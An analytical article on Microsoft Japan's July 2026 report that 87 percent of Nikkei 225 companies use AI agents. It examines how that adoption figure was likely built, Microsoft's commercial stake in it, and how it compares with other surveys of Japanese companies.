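# Microsoft Japan's report that 87% of Nikkei 225 companies use AI agents

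## What Microsoft Japan reported in July 2026

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft Japan published a blog post titled 日経225企業の87％がAIエージェントを活用, or "87 percent of Nikkei 225 companies use AI agents". The Nikkei 225 is a share index of 225 large companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, drawing on data and tools, with limited human input. Microsoft Japan also advised that the key to getting value from agents is to redesign the organization, changing work processes, roles, responsibilities and management to suit them.

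The 87% figure is a count that anyone who knew the test and had the records could check. Checking the advice, which is a claim about cause and effect, would require comparing companies that reorganized with similar companies that did not. Neither claim is strong evidence for the other, since every company in the index could be using agents and getting nothing for the money, or a handful could be getting a great deal. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in what it reports because it sells the agents it is counting.

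The outline of the post comes from クラウド Watch (Cloud Watch)'s *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」* (2026), a 28 July news report on a Japanese business computing site. According to its summary, Microsoft Japan described how companies are using agents, then gave examples from customers and from its own offices. According to a subheading, the post also explained two products, Copilot Cowork and Microsoft Scout. The claim that redesign is key appears in the headline, which attributes it to Microsoft Japan and puts the words for "redesigning the organization" in quotation marks. Microsoft Japan may well have included qualifications that the headline and summary omit.

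The headline also doesn't say what redesign is "the key" to. Microsoft's other publications of the same year make the intended meaning fairly clear. In its *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), the May edition of its annual study of work, Microsoft argues that agents take over execution and so widen what people can do, and then asks whether organizations "are built to capture it". Redesign is therefore the key to capturing a gain that, according to Microsoft, the technology already offers. This is a stronger position than it may look, because it blames any disappointing result on the customer's organization rather than the software.

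### The 225 companies

The newspaper publisher Nikkei calculates the Nikkei 225 and chooses its members from the top tier of the Tokyo exchange, based on how heavily their shares trade and the balance among industries. Toyota and Sony are both members. Newspapers and broadcasters quote the index daily as shorthand for the Japanese stock market. A software company would probably pick it because it is so familiar and Japanese managers associate it with the country's best-known employers.

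An adoption rate is the percentage of companies that meet a stated test of use. It normally counts each company once, although the Nikkei 225 index itself gives more weight to companies with higher share prices. On that basis, 87 percent is 195 or 196 companies, depending on rounding, which leaves 29 or 30 that did not meet the test.

The companies in the Nikkei 225 are unusual in Japan, which has more than three million businesses, most of them small. Index members have IT departments, software budgets and long-standing contracts with large suppliers that a small parts workshop lacks, so the 87 percent figure does not show how widely small businesses use agents. It also does not measure how many employees in each company use agents or how much of the company's work involves them. A manufacturer with 100,000 staff counts once whether fifty of them use an agent or all of them do.

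### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers questions, and the person using it does the rest of the work. Suppose an employee is preparing for a monthly sales meeting. With a chatbot, the employee finds the figures, pastes them in, asks for a summary, copies it into a slide and writes to the two branches whose numbers are missing. With an agent, the employee asks for the meeting materials. The agent opens the sales spreadsheet, compares the month with the previous one, drafts the slides, finds that two branches have sent no figures and prepares a reminder to each, perhaps stopping for approval before sending them. Both programs may run on the same language model, but the agent has access to the files and the mail system and can use the result of one step to take the next.

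Microsoft defines agents similarly. Its customer guide, *Get started with Cowork*, describes them as specialized assistants that extend Copilot, the company's AI assistant, by automating repetitive tasks and carrying out multi-step actions. Customers can use ready-made agents or make their own.

The two products in the July post are among the more autonomous systems that definition covers. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026), published three days after the Japanese post, presents Copilot Cowork as a system that takes a task from the user, carries it out from start to finish and returns the result. Scout, the company's first "autopilot agent", stays active in the background with its own identity and permissions, so it does not wait for a user to prompt it.

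Other agents do much simpler work. At a Microsoft Japan press briefing on 13 November 2026, the drug maker Santen Pharmaceutical showed an agent that helps its sales representatives rehearse conversations through role-play. It is one of more than 4,000 that people at Santen have made, according to IT Leaders' *アンバサダー”が現場のAI活用を牽引、約4000のエージェントを構築* (2026). Such an agent may be very useful, but it is very different from software that works unattended under its own identity, and the phrase "uses AI agents" can cover both.

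Copilot Cowork became generally available only in June 2026, less than two months before the post. Large Japanese companies seldom buy software quickly, so a product that new is unlikely to account for most of the 87 percent adoption rate. The number more likely rests mainly on older and simpler agents, and the post probably included Cowork and Scout to show where Microsoft thinks agents are heading. Readers who see the percentage alongside the product descriptions could easily conclude that 87 percent of these companies have handed whole jobs to autonomous software, which the figure does not support.

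### Redesigning the organization

In the sales meeting example, the company could give its employee an agent and leave the work otherwise unchanged. The branches would still send monthly reports, the employee would still assemble slides, though in less time, and the managers would still meet on the same day to look at them.

In an organizational redesign, the company might first ask why the branches write monthly reports at all, now that an agent can read the sales records every morning. It could drop the reports, call a meeting only when the figures move beyond a set limit, make one manager answerable for errors in the agent's output, and have the employee who used to build slides follow up with customers. It would then have to change that employee's targets, and probably the manager's as well. Most of these changes have little to do with software, and people whose standing depends on the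 old process would resist some of them.

Microsoft calls a company that has made this change a Frontier Firm. Its guide *Becoming a Frontier Firm* defines such a company as "AI-operated but human-led", meaning that Copilot and agents handle a growing share of tasks and decisions while people supply oversight, creativity and strategic direction. The definition sets no threshold for "a growing share", so an outsider could not easily tell which companies qualify, which makes a claim that Frontier Firms do better hard to test.

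Microsoft's advice draws partly on its own research. BusinessDay's *Microsoft unveils frontier firms model for AI driven workplaces* describes a Microsoft report based on trillions of anonymized signals from Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office programs, and a survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries. Microsoft concluded that workers are adopting AI faster than many organizations are adapting their internal systems. This is plausible, but it doesn't show whether closing that gap would increase revenue or improve work, and a survey of workers at one point in time is weak evidence on that question.

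### Microsoft's stake in Japan

In 2026, the year the post appeared, Microsoft also announced that it would invest $10 billion (about ¥1.6 trillion) in Japan from 2026 through 2029, in addition to the $2.9 billion it had announced in April 2024. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who met Microsoft's president Brad Smith in Tokyo for the announcement, called it the company's largest investment in the country.

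Microsoft divided the plan into three areas, technology, trust and talent, but did not publish how much money goes to each. The only individual commitment with a published amount is a $1 million grant program for researchers. The main technology item besides Microsoft's own data centers is an arrangement with two Japanese companies, Sakura Internet and SoftBank. They will offer computing power for AI through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, while the data stays in Japan. This is meant for customers who need a Japanese operator, for instance to develop Japanese language models. The trust area covers cybersecurity cooperation with the National Cybersecurity Office and the National Police Agency.

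The talent part is the most relevant to agents. Microsoft committed to training one million engineers and developers by 2030 with Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank, and it is opening basic AI courses to about 580,000 more people through a union of electrical and electronics workers. To justify the effort, it cited a forecast from Japan's economy ministry that the country will be short 3.26 million AI and robotics workers by 2040. The engineers' curriculum consists of Azure, Microsoft Foundry, GitHub, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, all Microsoft products. Engineers with that training will tend to build agents with Microsoft's tools, and several of the partner companies are in the Nikkei 225.

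The investment announcement also reports that 94 percent of Nikkei 225 companies use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Counterpoint Research's *Microsoft’s New AI Strategy Unveiled in Tokyo* (2025), an analyst firm's note on a Microsoft event in March 2025, put that share at 85 percent. These two figures measure Copilot use, so they aren't comparable with the 87 percent figure, which measures the use of agents. Microsoft has also reported that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use agents.

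Microsoft also reported in the investment announcement that nearly one in five Japanese people of working age use generative AI tools, compared with roughly one in six worldwide. This share can be much lower than the 94 percent figure for companies because a company counts as a user even if only some of its staff use the software. The share of people is a better measure of how far AI has entered Japanese working life.

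A week after the blog post, on 3 August, Microsoft Japan's president Miki Tsusaka (津坂美樹) briefed the press on strategy for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 July. クラウド Watch's *日本マイクロソフトが描く業務プロセス変革と最新セキュリティ戦略* (2026) gives the themes as business process transformation and the latest in security, so the post's message about changing how work is done also became part of the year's sales strategy. Tsusaka recalled becoming president in February 2023, just as the generative AI boom began, and admitted to not having expected the industry to change so much. Tsusaka also said that the spread of AI in Japan is accelerating even by world standards, though Microsoft's own comparison puts Japan's level of adoption only a little above the global average.

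Microsoft Japan was already promoting AI agents in January, when its president, 津坂 (2026), promised in *2026 New Year's Greetings from the President of Microsoft Japan* to help companies, local governments and schools create new value through Copilot and agents. By September, the parent company was moving from three financial reporting segments to two, one of them named "Agents and Infra", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI* (2026). When Microsoft publishes a high adoption rate for agents, it is describing demand for a line of business that its investors will follow every quarter. The high rate also puts pressure on the remaining 29 or 30 companies, which now know they are in the minority.

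Microsoft's interest in the redesign claim is easier to miss, because advice to reorganize sounds disinterested when it tells customers that buying the software will not be enough. At the beginning of July, Hess (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches US$2.5 B unit to guide enterprise AI adoption* that Microsoft was setting up a $2.5 billion business unit to guide companies through AI adoption, with engineers who work inside the customer's organization. A company that accepts the advice of 27 July will want roughly that kind of help. The advice also gives a company that bought agents and saw little return a reason to go further with them before it considers giving them up.

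Microsoft chose what to count, where to set the threshold for "use" and which customers to present as examples, and its commercial interest affects those choices. That interest does not make either claim false. The company can see how customers use its products, which no outside surveyor can, and its staff have watched many companies try to use agents.

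## How the 87 percent figure is built and what it can show

An adoption rate depends on which companies are included, what a company must do to qualify as a user, the period covered, the products included and the records used. クラウド Watch's headline and summary of the July post specify only the companies, those in the Nikkei 225. Unless the post itself explains the other four, readers can't tell what Microsoft Japan counted as using AI agents.

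The post's title uses the word 活用 (*katsuyō*), which means putting something to good use, rather than 導入 (*dōnyū*), the usual word for installing a new system. Japanese companies write 活用 about almost any software they own, so the word doesn't show that Microsoft Japan checked whether anybody was using the agents well.

The denominator is the most reliable part of the figure because the Nikkei 225 is a public list. Microsoft Japan did not need to draw a sample if it had data on every member. Both 195 companies (86.7 percent) and 196 (87.1 percent) round to 87. Each company accounts for 0.44 of a percentage point, so a change of a point or two between announcements could come from three or four companies, or from changes to the index's membership, which Nikkei reviews twice a year.

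Many members of the index are holding companies, though, which makes it unclear what counts as a "company" using agents. Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, for example, owns a bank, a trust bank and a securities business, and most of the group's employees work for the subsidiaries. If Microsoft Japan counts agent use at any subsidiary, a large group has many chances to qualify. If it counts only use under the parent's own account, a group could have thousands of people using agents and still not qualify.

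### Microsoft's count of the Fortune 500

Microsoft has published its method for a very similar figure, the one for the Fortune 500, in a note at the end of its security report *Cyber Pulse* (2026). The figure also appears in the blog post that introduced the report on 10 February, *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*.

Microsoft used telemetry, the usage records it collects from its own products. It counted agents that customers had built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, its two tools for making agents with little or no programming, and that were "active" in the last 28 days of November 2025. Microsoft calls an agent active if somebody has deployed it to production, which normally means releasing it for real work rather than testing, and it had some "real activity" during the 28 days. A single engagement with a user is enough activity for an agent that responds to people, as is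 a single run for an agent that works by itself.

Microsoft does not state how many active agents a company needs to be counted, but the natural reading is that one is enough. If so, more than 400 of the 500 companies had at least one agent that did at least one thing in November.

People who repeated the figure, including Microsoft's own staff, dropped some of its conditions. The February headline leaves out the low-code tools. A Microsoft press release for the Baltic countries has "80% of large enterprises" in its headline and describes "many" of the agents as built with those tools, although Microsoft counted only agents built with them. *Majority of Fortune 500 firms now using AI agents*, an article by Chambers in a trade magazine published with Microsoft's support, states that adoption rose by 42 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 29 percent in the United States and 19 percent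 in Asia. In the report, those numbers are shares of the world's active agents, and they add up to 100 with the 10 percent for the rest of the Americas. A short headline about the Nikkei 225 is therefore weak evidence of what test a company had to meet to be counted.

Microsoft doesn't always count the same agents, either. The article it published three days after the Japanese post uses a measure called Monthly Active Agents, which has the same 28-day window and also requires only one day of use or one run. But this measure includes SharePoint agents, which answer questions about the documents on a company's internal sites, and it doesn't require agents to be in production. Every SharePoint site comes with a ready-made agent. If Microsoft used this measure to count companies, a company could qualify because one employee asked one question, even if nobody there had built an agent.

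Microsoft Japan may have used either definition or neither. It could instead have counted contracts, which would include companies that pay for agents but never use them, or asked its customers. The table compares what Microsoft has disclosed about the Fortune 500 figure with the title and summary of the Japanese post.

| | Fortune 500 figure | Nikkei 225 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | More than 80 percent (at least 401 companies) | 87 percent (195 or 196 companies) |
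| Test of use | An agent in production with at least one user engagement or one autonomous run | Not in the title or summary |
| Period | Last 28 days of November 2025 | Not in the title or summary |
| Products | Agents from Copilot Studio and Agent Builder | Not in the title or summary |
| Source of data | Microsoft's telemetry | Not in the title or summary |

The two results don't show that large Japanese companies are ahead of American ones. The American data were eight months old when the Japanese post appeared, and agents were spreading quickly during that period. The American figure, "more than 80 percent," could also mean 81 percent or 89.

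### The Copilot figures of 85 and 94 percent

According to Counterpoint Research, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the 85 percent figure for Copilot (191 or 192 companies) at an event in Tokyo on 27 March 2025. He added that many of these companies had set up specialized teams to use Copilot. The 94 percent figure (211 or 212 companies) comes from Microsoft's announcement of its investment in Japan. *Microsoft commits US$10bil to Japan AI* (2026), published in The Star on Monday 6 April, suggests that Microsoft made the announcement on Friday 3 April 2026.

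Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated, and the two may not cover the same product. Counterpoint Research reports that Nadella referred to "Microsoft Copilot", a name Microsoft uses for a family of assistants, some of them free. The 2026 announcement specifies Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid product. If both figures refer to the paid product, about 20 more companies adopted it in a year. If Nadella's figure included other Copilot products, the paid product grew by more than that.

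A company can use Copilot or agents without using the other. An employee who asks Copilot to shorten an email has used Copilot but no agent, and a company can put a Copilot Studio agent on its website to answer customers without buying Microsoft 365 Copilot for any employees. The 7-point difference between 94 and 87 percent therefore doesn't measure how many companies have Copilot but no agents. If 211 companies use Copilot and 195 use agents, at least 181 of the 225 must use both (211 + 195 − 225), assuming that the index's membership hardly changed between April and July and that no company stopped using either.

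In the Fortune 500, too, the share of companies that have adopted Copilot is higher than the share reported to use agents. More than 90 percent have adopted Copilot, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. This is roughly what one would expect, since a company usually buys the assistant first and its staff then start making agents with it.

### Adoption and depth of use

Adoption can be very high even when depth of use, meaning how many employees use agents and how much of the work involves them, is very low.

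Even if 87 percent of the companies use agents, more than 95 percent of their employees could be non-users. Suppose each of the 225 companies has 10,000 employees, and 196 of the companies use agents, with 5 percent of the staff, or 500 people, using them at each. That makes 98,000 users among 2.25 million employees, or about 4.4 percent.

If half the staff in each adopting company used agents, the share of all employees would be almost 44 percent. If only ten people in each company did, it would be below 0.1 percent. The adoption rate is 87 percent every time. Nor is 4.4 percent of the staff the same as 4.4 percent of the work. If each user hands agents a tenth of the working week, agents are involved in about 0.44 percent of all the hours worked. (Real members of the index differ enormously in size, so the true share of staff would depend heavily on a few very large employers.)

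A low threshold also favors large companies because they have more employees who might meet it. If each employee of a 20,000-person company independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying an agent in a given 28-day period, the chance that nobody does is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 13.5 percent. The company has an 86.5 percent chance of qualifying as a user of agents, with an average of only two users. An index of such companies would have an adoption rate close to Microsoft Japan's figure and almost no use of agents. The Nikkei 225 surely doesn't look like this, since colleagues copy one another and many of these companies have deliberately bought agents. But if a single use was enough to qualify, the 87 percent figure alone cannot rule this scenario out.

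Most companies begin with a pilot with one team, and under a threshold of one active agent, that pilot counts as much as a rollout to every department. IT Leaders reported more than 4,000 agents at Santen Pharmaceutical, but the company would add only one to such a count, the same as when its first agent went into use. After a company passes the threshold, it can change the rate only by giving up agents.

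Companies can also meet a low threshold for using agents very quickly. According to Microsoft, half of the Fortune 500 were using Copilot Cowork within six months of the project's start, which is too little time for companies of that size to reorganize their work. How advanced an agent is doesn't show how much a company uses it. The consulting firm EY, one of Microsoft's customer examples, has a fairly autonomous agent that negotiates with suppliers and prepares purchase orders. It has supported just over 200 transactions since a pilot in October 2025, a tiny number for a global firm, though EY expects 1,500 over the next year.

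### Errors in both directions

If Microsoft Japan relied on telemetry like that behind the Fortune 500 figure, some of the 29 or 30 companies that did not meet its criterion probably use agents too. A count of agents from Copilot Studio and Agent Builder excludes those from Salesforce, OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source OpenClaw, which Fortune (2026) lists as Microsoft's competitors in agents. Each vendor has records of its own customers. Salesforce (2026) publishes a separate index, in which agent deployments more than doubled in a year. Adding its customers to Microsoft's would double-count the many large companies that buy from both.

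The Fortune 500 count also leaves out some agents on Microsoft's own platforms. *Cyber Pulse* names Fabric and Foundry as other places where customers build them. Foundry is for professional developers, so a company that wants an agent to run part of a core process may well build it there. The count would have left out a company whose only agent was a serious one built in Foundry, while counting a company where one employee had made an agent to reword emails and used it once.

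That second company illustrates the opposite error, in which a low threshold counts trivial use. A company can pass because someone tried an agent out of curiosity, or because it has an agent that does very little. Many agents built in Agent Builder are little more than a chatbot with standing instructions and a folder of documents. A stricter test can give a much lower figure. *TOPIX100企業の生成AI本番運用66社、AIエージェントは6社にとどまる マーケティングプランナー調査* (久遠, 2026) reports a study that found only 6 of 100 leading Tokyo-listed companies running agents in production.

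These errors don't cancel out. Counting other vendors' agents could add at most 30 companies, because the index has 225 members, but any of the 195 or 196 already counted could be using agents only trivially. If the method resembles the American one, 87 percent probably slightly understates the share of index members with an agent in use somewhere and greatly overstates the share that depend on agents for important work.

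Surveys can cover every vendor's products, but a person who answers for a whole company, as in the Teikoku Databank survey behind Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers* (2026), may not know what individual employees have tried. Telemetry is better at detecting a single user in an accounts department, even if the IT department never approved the agent, but it is debatable whether one such user should make the whole company count as an adopter.

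### Data that would show depth

Microsoft has begun to treat adoption as the measure of an earlier phase, which it associates in its article of 30 July with deployments, licenses and hours saved. It predicts more attention to depth of use, but most of the depth figures it gives are growth rates. The number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats rose more than sevenfold in a year, and the number of large customers that have given Copilot to most of their office workers grew by nearly 75 percent in a quarter. Without the starting numbers, sevenfold could mean from 2 customers to 14 or from 100 to 700. Microsoft does give a worldwide total of more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, but that total covers the assistant in all countries, not the people who use agents in Japan.

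Microsoft calculates the share of a customer's users who are active each month and calls anything above 80 percent high usage. If "users" means only people with a license, a company with 100,000 employees that bought 100 licenses could reach high usage with 81 active users.

The most useful number would be the share of each Nikkei 225 company's employees who used an agent in a given month. Listed Japanese companies already publish their headcounts in annual securities reports, and Microsoft Japan could release the results without naming the companies. The median across the 225 companies would show whether typical use is closer to 1 percent of staff or 50 percent, and a count of companies above a few fixed levels would show how much use varies between companies. Repeat use also matters, because a monthly adoption rate might not change even if most of the people who tried an agent in April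 had stopped using it by July.

Headcounts still don't measure how much of the work agents do. A company has to measure that one process at a time. The market research firm Kantar, another of Microsoft's examples, reports that a system of about ten agents handles roughly 40 percent of its employees' personnel queries, up from zero in February. Its target is 95 percent by the end of the year. Because Kantar's figure is a share of a defined body of work and has a starting date, it is much more informative than a total of agents built, such as the 900 that Microsoft reports for the American health insurer Premera Blue Cross.

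Frequent use is not always the aim, either. At the clothing company Levi Strauss, an agent went through 1,100 finance procedures and cataloged 18,000 tasks in a single day, giving the company a new view of the department's work. Telemetry that counted days of use would record this as one day.

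## How the figure compares with other surveys of Japanese companies

Surveys put the share of Japanese companies using AI in 2025 and 2026 at between about a third and nearly nine tenths. Most of them cover generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), and only a few cover agents. None uses the Nikkei 225 as its sample, so comparing their results with Microsoft Japan's 87 percent requires checking which companies answered and what they were asked.

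### Surveys of AI and generative AI

Teikoku Databank, a private research firm, found the lowest rate of generative AI use. Of the 10,312 businesses that gave valid answers in March 2026, 34.5 percent used it, according to Kyodo News. The share was 29.6 percent among companies with five or fewer employees and 63.6 percent among those with more than 1,000. Bans explain almost none of the non-use, since only 0.4 percent of companies have one.

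The Finance Ministry's special survey on AI use in the regions, *地域におけるAI活用を巡る現状* (2026), found far more users. The ministry's regional bureaus interviewed 1,103 companies between December 2025 and early January 2026, and 75 percent used AI, up from 11 percent about five years before. The rate was 89 percent for large companies, 66 percent for mid-sized ones and 65 percent for small ones. But the bureaus interviewed companies they already consult for their economic reports, and 463 of the 1,103 were large. *AI use at Japanese companies surges*, an article on the human resources site HCAMag, reported the result as "three in four businesses in Japan", which such a sample can't support. The ministry also counted AI of any kind, including cameras that inspect car parts and driverless carts in a factory, neither of which needs a language model.

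*企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), a chapter of the annual white paper from the communications ministry (総務省), reports that 86.4 percent of Japanese companies use generative AI for at least one kind of work, according to people who work there. That is almost the same as Microsoft Japan's figure, and up from 55.2 percent a year earlier. The ministry left out the 7.4 percent of Japanese respondents who didn't know their company's policy on generative AI. If none of their companies used it, the rate would drop to 80 percent.

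Respondents from large companies also make up most of that sample. Among them, 74.0 percent reported a policy of using generative AI, compared with 58.1 percent of respondents at smaller companies. The overall share is 68.9 percent, which implies that about two thirds of the respondents work at large companies ((68.9 − 58.1) ÷ (74.0 − 58.1) ≈ 0.68).

*DX動向2026* (2026), a report by the Japanese government's information technology agency, IPA, is based on a survey of companies from mid-April to mid-June 2026, just before Microsoft Japan's post. In that survey, 44.0 percent of companies had adopted generative AI, up from 22.6 percent a year earlier. But only 42.3 percent had adopted AI of any kind, including generative AI, and another 15.7 percent were trying it out. The overall adoption rate should be at least as high as the rate for generative AI, so the two figures can't both be exactly right,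 and differences of a point or two between surveys like these mean little. Among companies that had adopted, were trying or were considering generative AI, 63.3 percent had individuals using it for work, but only 11.9 percent had built it into a department's processes.

In January 2026, JIPDEC, the foundation that runs Japan's privacy certification mark, and the research firm ITR surveyed 1,107 companies with at least 50 employees about how mature their use of AI was. One person answered for each company, a supervisor or manager on ITR's panel who worked in an area such as IT, planning or personnel, according to JIPDEC's *企業IT利活用動向調査2026 集計結果* (2026). JIPDEC's *AI活用成熟度は二極化、入出力データに関する課題感は導入後も継続* (2026) reports that organizational use was still at a preparatory stage in 60 percent of the companies. ITR's analyst 入谷 (2026) reports in *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* that 36 percent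 used AI at the level of the business.

### Surveys that ask about agents

JUAS, an association of companies that use information systems, surveys listed companies and others of similar standing, so its sample is closer to the Nikkei 225 than Teikoku Databank's. JUAS's *企業IT動向調査報告書2026* (2026) reports responses from heads of IT at 957 of the 4,500 companies approached, collected between 5 September and 24 October 2025. However, nearly two thirds of the 957 companies have fewer than 1,000 employees, and only a tenth have 5,000 or more.

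JUAS asked companies what part their IT departments play in building an in-house platform for generative AI, including agents. *企業IT動向調査2026* (2026), a set of slides on the results, reports that the IT department was leading this work and already had results at 9.6 percent of companies, was leading it but still verifying the results at 25.3 percent, and was considering it at 25.2 percent. Another department was responsible at 10.1 percent, and the remaining 29.9 percent did nothing or left the matter to individuals. At most 45 percent therefore had a platform or were working on one. Some of those platforms probably offer only a chatbot, so the share using agents would be lower.

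IPA asked which departments use agents and found low rates in every department, even though it asked only companies with at least some interest in generative AI. The communications ministry asked whether employees have the technical means to build AI applications or agents, and 15.3 percent of the Japanese respondents to that question said yes (16.6 percent at large companies). This is hard to reconcile with an 87 percent adoption rate if employees build most agents for themselves, but respondents may well not know that their company's Microsoft software includes a tool for building them.

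Only 6 of the 100 leading Tokyo-listed companies in a study reported by 久遠 ran agents in production, which is the hardest result to reconcile with Microsoft Japan's 87%. Those companies are about as large as the members of the Nikkei 225, so size can't explain the difference. According to the headline, 66 of the 100 ran generative AI in production, so the researchers could evidently detect AI use at most of these companies. If they relied on company disclosures, they would have missed small agents, such as one that sends reminder emails for the accounts department, because companies don't announce them. Otherwise, most large Japanese companies had yet to release an agent for real work.

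The stage matters because Japanese companies publicize agents long before employees depend on them. Among the communications ministry's examples, the insurer Meiji Yasuda is planning agents that prepare sales proposals unprompted. The drug maker Rohto announced a trial in December 2025 in which several agents would coordinate purchasing and stock. The air conditioner maker Daikin has already introduced an agent, developed with Hitachi, that diagnoses faults in factory equipment. All three could say they use agents if a survey question were loosely worded.

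| Source | When | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teikoku Databank, in Kyodo News | March 2026 | 10,312 businesses | Use of generative AI | 34.5%; 63.6% above 1,000 employees |
| Finance Ministry | December 2025 to January 2026 | 1,103 companies in regular contact with its bureaus | Use of any AI | 75%; 89% of large companies |
| Communications ministry (総務省) | Fiscal year 2025 | People answering for their companies, about two thirds of them at large ones | Generative AI in at least one kind of work | 86.4% |
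| IPA | April to June 2026 | Companies in Japan | Adoption of generative AI | 44.0% |
| JIPDEC and ITR | January 2026 | 1,107 companies with 50 or more employees | AI use at the level of the business | 36% |
| JUAS | September to October 2025 | 957 listed and similar companies | In-house generative AI platform, agents included, in place or under way | At most 45% |
| Study reported by 久遠 | Published 2026 | 100 leading Tokyo-listed companies | Agents in production | 6% |
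| Microsoft Japan | Published July 2026 | Nikkei 225 companies | "Use" of agents | 87% |

### Why 34.5 and 87 percent can both be true

Company size is the obvious explanation for the gap. Teikoku Databank's overall rate is close to the rate for its smallest companies, so small businesses must make up much of its sample. If Nikkei 225 companies used generative AI at the 63.6 percent rate Teikoku Databank found for companies with over 1,000 employees, 143 of the 225 would use it, compared with the 195 or 196 implied by Microsoft Japan's figure. By this rough estimate, size accounts for 29 of the 52.5 percentage points between Microsoft Japan's figure and Teikoku Databank's overall rate, a little over half.

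But many index members have tens of thousands of employees, and they may be much more likely to use generative AI than a company with 2,000. The difference can be roughly extrapolated from Teikoku Databank's figures by assuming that a typical company has 3 employees in the smallest group and 2,000 in the largest, and that the odds of using generative AI (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor with every tenfold increase in size. The odds are 0.42 in the smallest group and 1.75 in the largest, so that factor is about 1.66. At 20,000 employees the odds would be about 2.9, for an adoption rate of 74 percent. The rate would reach 87 percent only at more than 900,000 employees. The real curve could be steeper at the top, so size could still explain the 87 percent figure, but on these numbers size alone probably isn't enough.

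The difference in technology makes the gap harder to explain. An agent built on a language model is a form of generative AI, so any company that uses agents also uses generative AI. If the same people answered both questions consistently, the rate for agents could not be higher than the rate for generative AI. Asking about all AI helps explain the Finance Ministry's high figures, but not why the reported rate for agents is higher than the rate for generative AI.

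Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and what they take "use" to mean. A manager may answer no to Teikoku Databank's question because the company has never bought a tool. Much less counts as use in the communications ministry's survey. For minutes and email, the most common kind of work in that survey, 35.2 percent of respondents said that employees use generative AI to speed up their own tasks, and only 11.3 percent said that the company had rebuilt the process around AI.

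Within a little over a year, Teikoku Databank, IPA and the communications ministry reported adoption rates of 34.5, 44.0 and 86.4 percent for the same technology in Japan. Sampling and wording can evidently change an adoption rate by 50 points, about the gap between Teikoku Databank's figure and Microsoft Japan's. Some samples make a high rate almost certain. PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026) covered managers with some involvement in introducing generative AI at organizations with sales of at least 50 billion yen, and such managers seldom work at companies without it.

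Usage records, such as payment records, can reveal tools that managers don't know about, but they have gaps too. *生成AI導入初期における中小企業の利用行動* (小西 and 久保, 2026) tracked smaller companies' use of generative AI from 2022 to 2025 through fees recorded in their cloud accounting software. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory or definition of "use", but it misses employees who use free versions.

Murata Manufacturing, an electronic component maker in the Nikkei 225, has 30,000 people using an in-house AI tool, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *AIは産業革命、問われる経営トップの覚悟* (2026), a sponsored report on an executive panel discussion. Microsoft's telemetry would probably not capture use of that tool.

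The four months between Teikoku Databank's survey and Microsoft Japan's post could also account for about seven points of the difference. In IPA's surveys, adoption of generative AI rose by 21.4 points in a year, or about 1.8 points a month.

Adding seven points for timing to the extrapolated 74 percent implies that roughly 80 percent of index members would have told Teikoku Databank in July that they use generative AI. It is then quite possible that 87 percent had an agent in use somewhere, provided that the count includes agents the respondent doesn't know about or wouldn't mention. The two results would be very hard to reconcile if Microsoft Japan had required regular use by a large part of the staff. The comparison therefore suggests, but can't prove, that Microsoft Japan set a low threshold for counting a company as a user.

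### Whether Japanese companies lag American ones

At the March 2026 panel where Murata's president described the in-house tool, Shintaro Okuno (奥野慎太郎), Asia-Pacific head of the consulting firm Bain & Company, argued that Japan is, if anything, ahead of the United States in individual use of AI but far behind in organizational use. 日経ビジネス電子版 reports the figures behind his argument. Generative AI was a top management priority for 26 percent of respondents in Japan and 74 percent in the United States. About a third of top managers in each country saw effects such as lower costs. Just over 20 percent in Japan saw growth effects such as new customers, compared with just over 50 percent in the United States.

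Bain sells advice on this kind of change, so Okuno, like Microsoft, has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. The growth figures also depend heavily on the question asked. IPA found that only 3.9 percent of Japanese companies reporting at least some effect from AI had higher sales or profits. Individual use may be higher in Japan than in the United States, but HCAMag cites Indeed Hiring Lab research in which only 18 percent of employees in Japan used AI in their jobs at least once a month.

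The communications ministry's survey is better evidence, because it covers four countries and separates adoption from organization. The table gives percentages of respondents.

| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in at least one kind of work | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 98.1 |
| Company-wide effort to transform the business with it | 21.5 | 35.6 | 20.7 | 40.9 |
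| No organized effort | 27.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Generative AI trained on company data or able to consult it | 24.5 | 57.2 | 54.4 | 73.0 |
| Employees able to build AI applications or agents | 15.3 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 31.1 |

Japan has nearly caught up with the United States in adoption, with the gap narrowing from 35 points to 4.5 in a year. The organizational gap is much wider. That is compatible with Microsoft Japan's 87 percent, because a company counts as an adopter long before it has made any organizational changes.

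The exact size of the organizational gap is uncertain. The American sample probably leans toward companies that already use generative AI, because 1.4 percent seems too low a share of companies without an organized effort around it in a country with so many small firms. Japanese respondents also chose "don't know" far more often (7.4 percent against 0.3 percent in the United States on the policy question), so some of the gap may reflect differences in what people know about their employers or in how willing they are to guess. Japan is not last on every measure, since slightly fewer German respondents reported a company-wide effort.

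Only about a quarter of the Japanese respondents said their companies had connected generative AI to company data. Japan's lag here is the most convincing of these differences, because the connection is specific technical work that respondents don't have to judge by impression. It also matters more for agents than for chatbots, since an agent has to find the figures that an employee would otherwise paste in.

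## How the agents work and how companies control them

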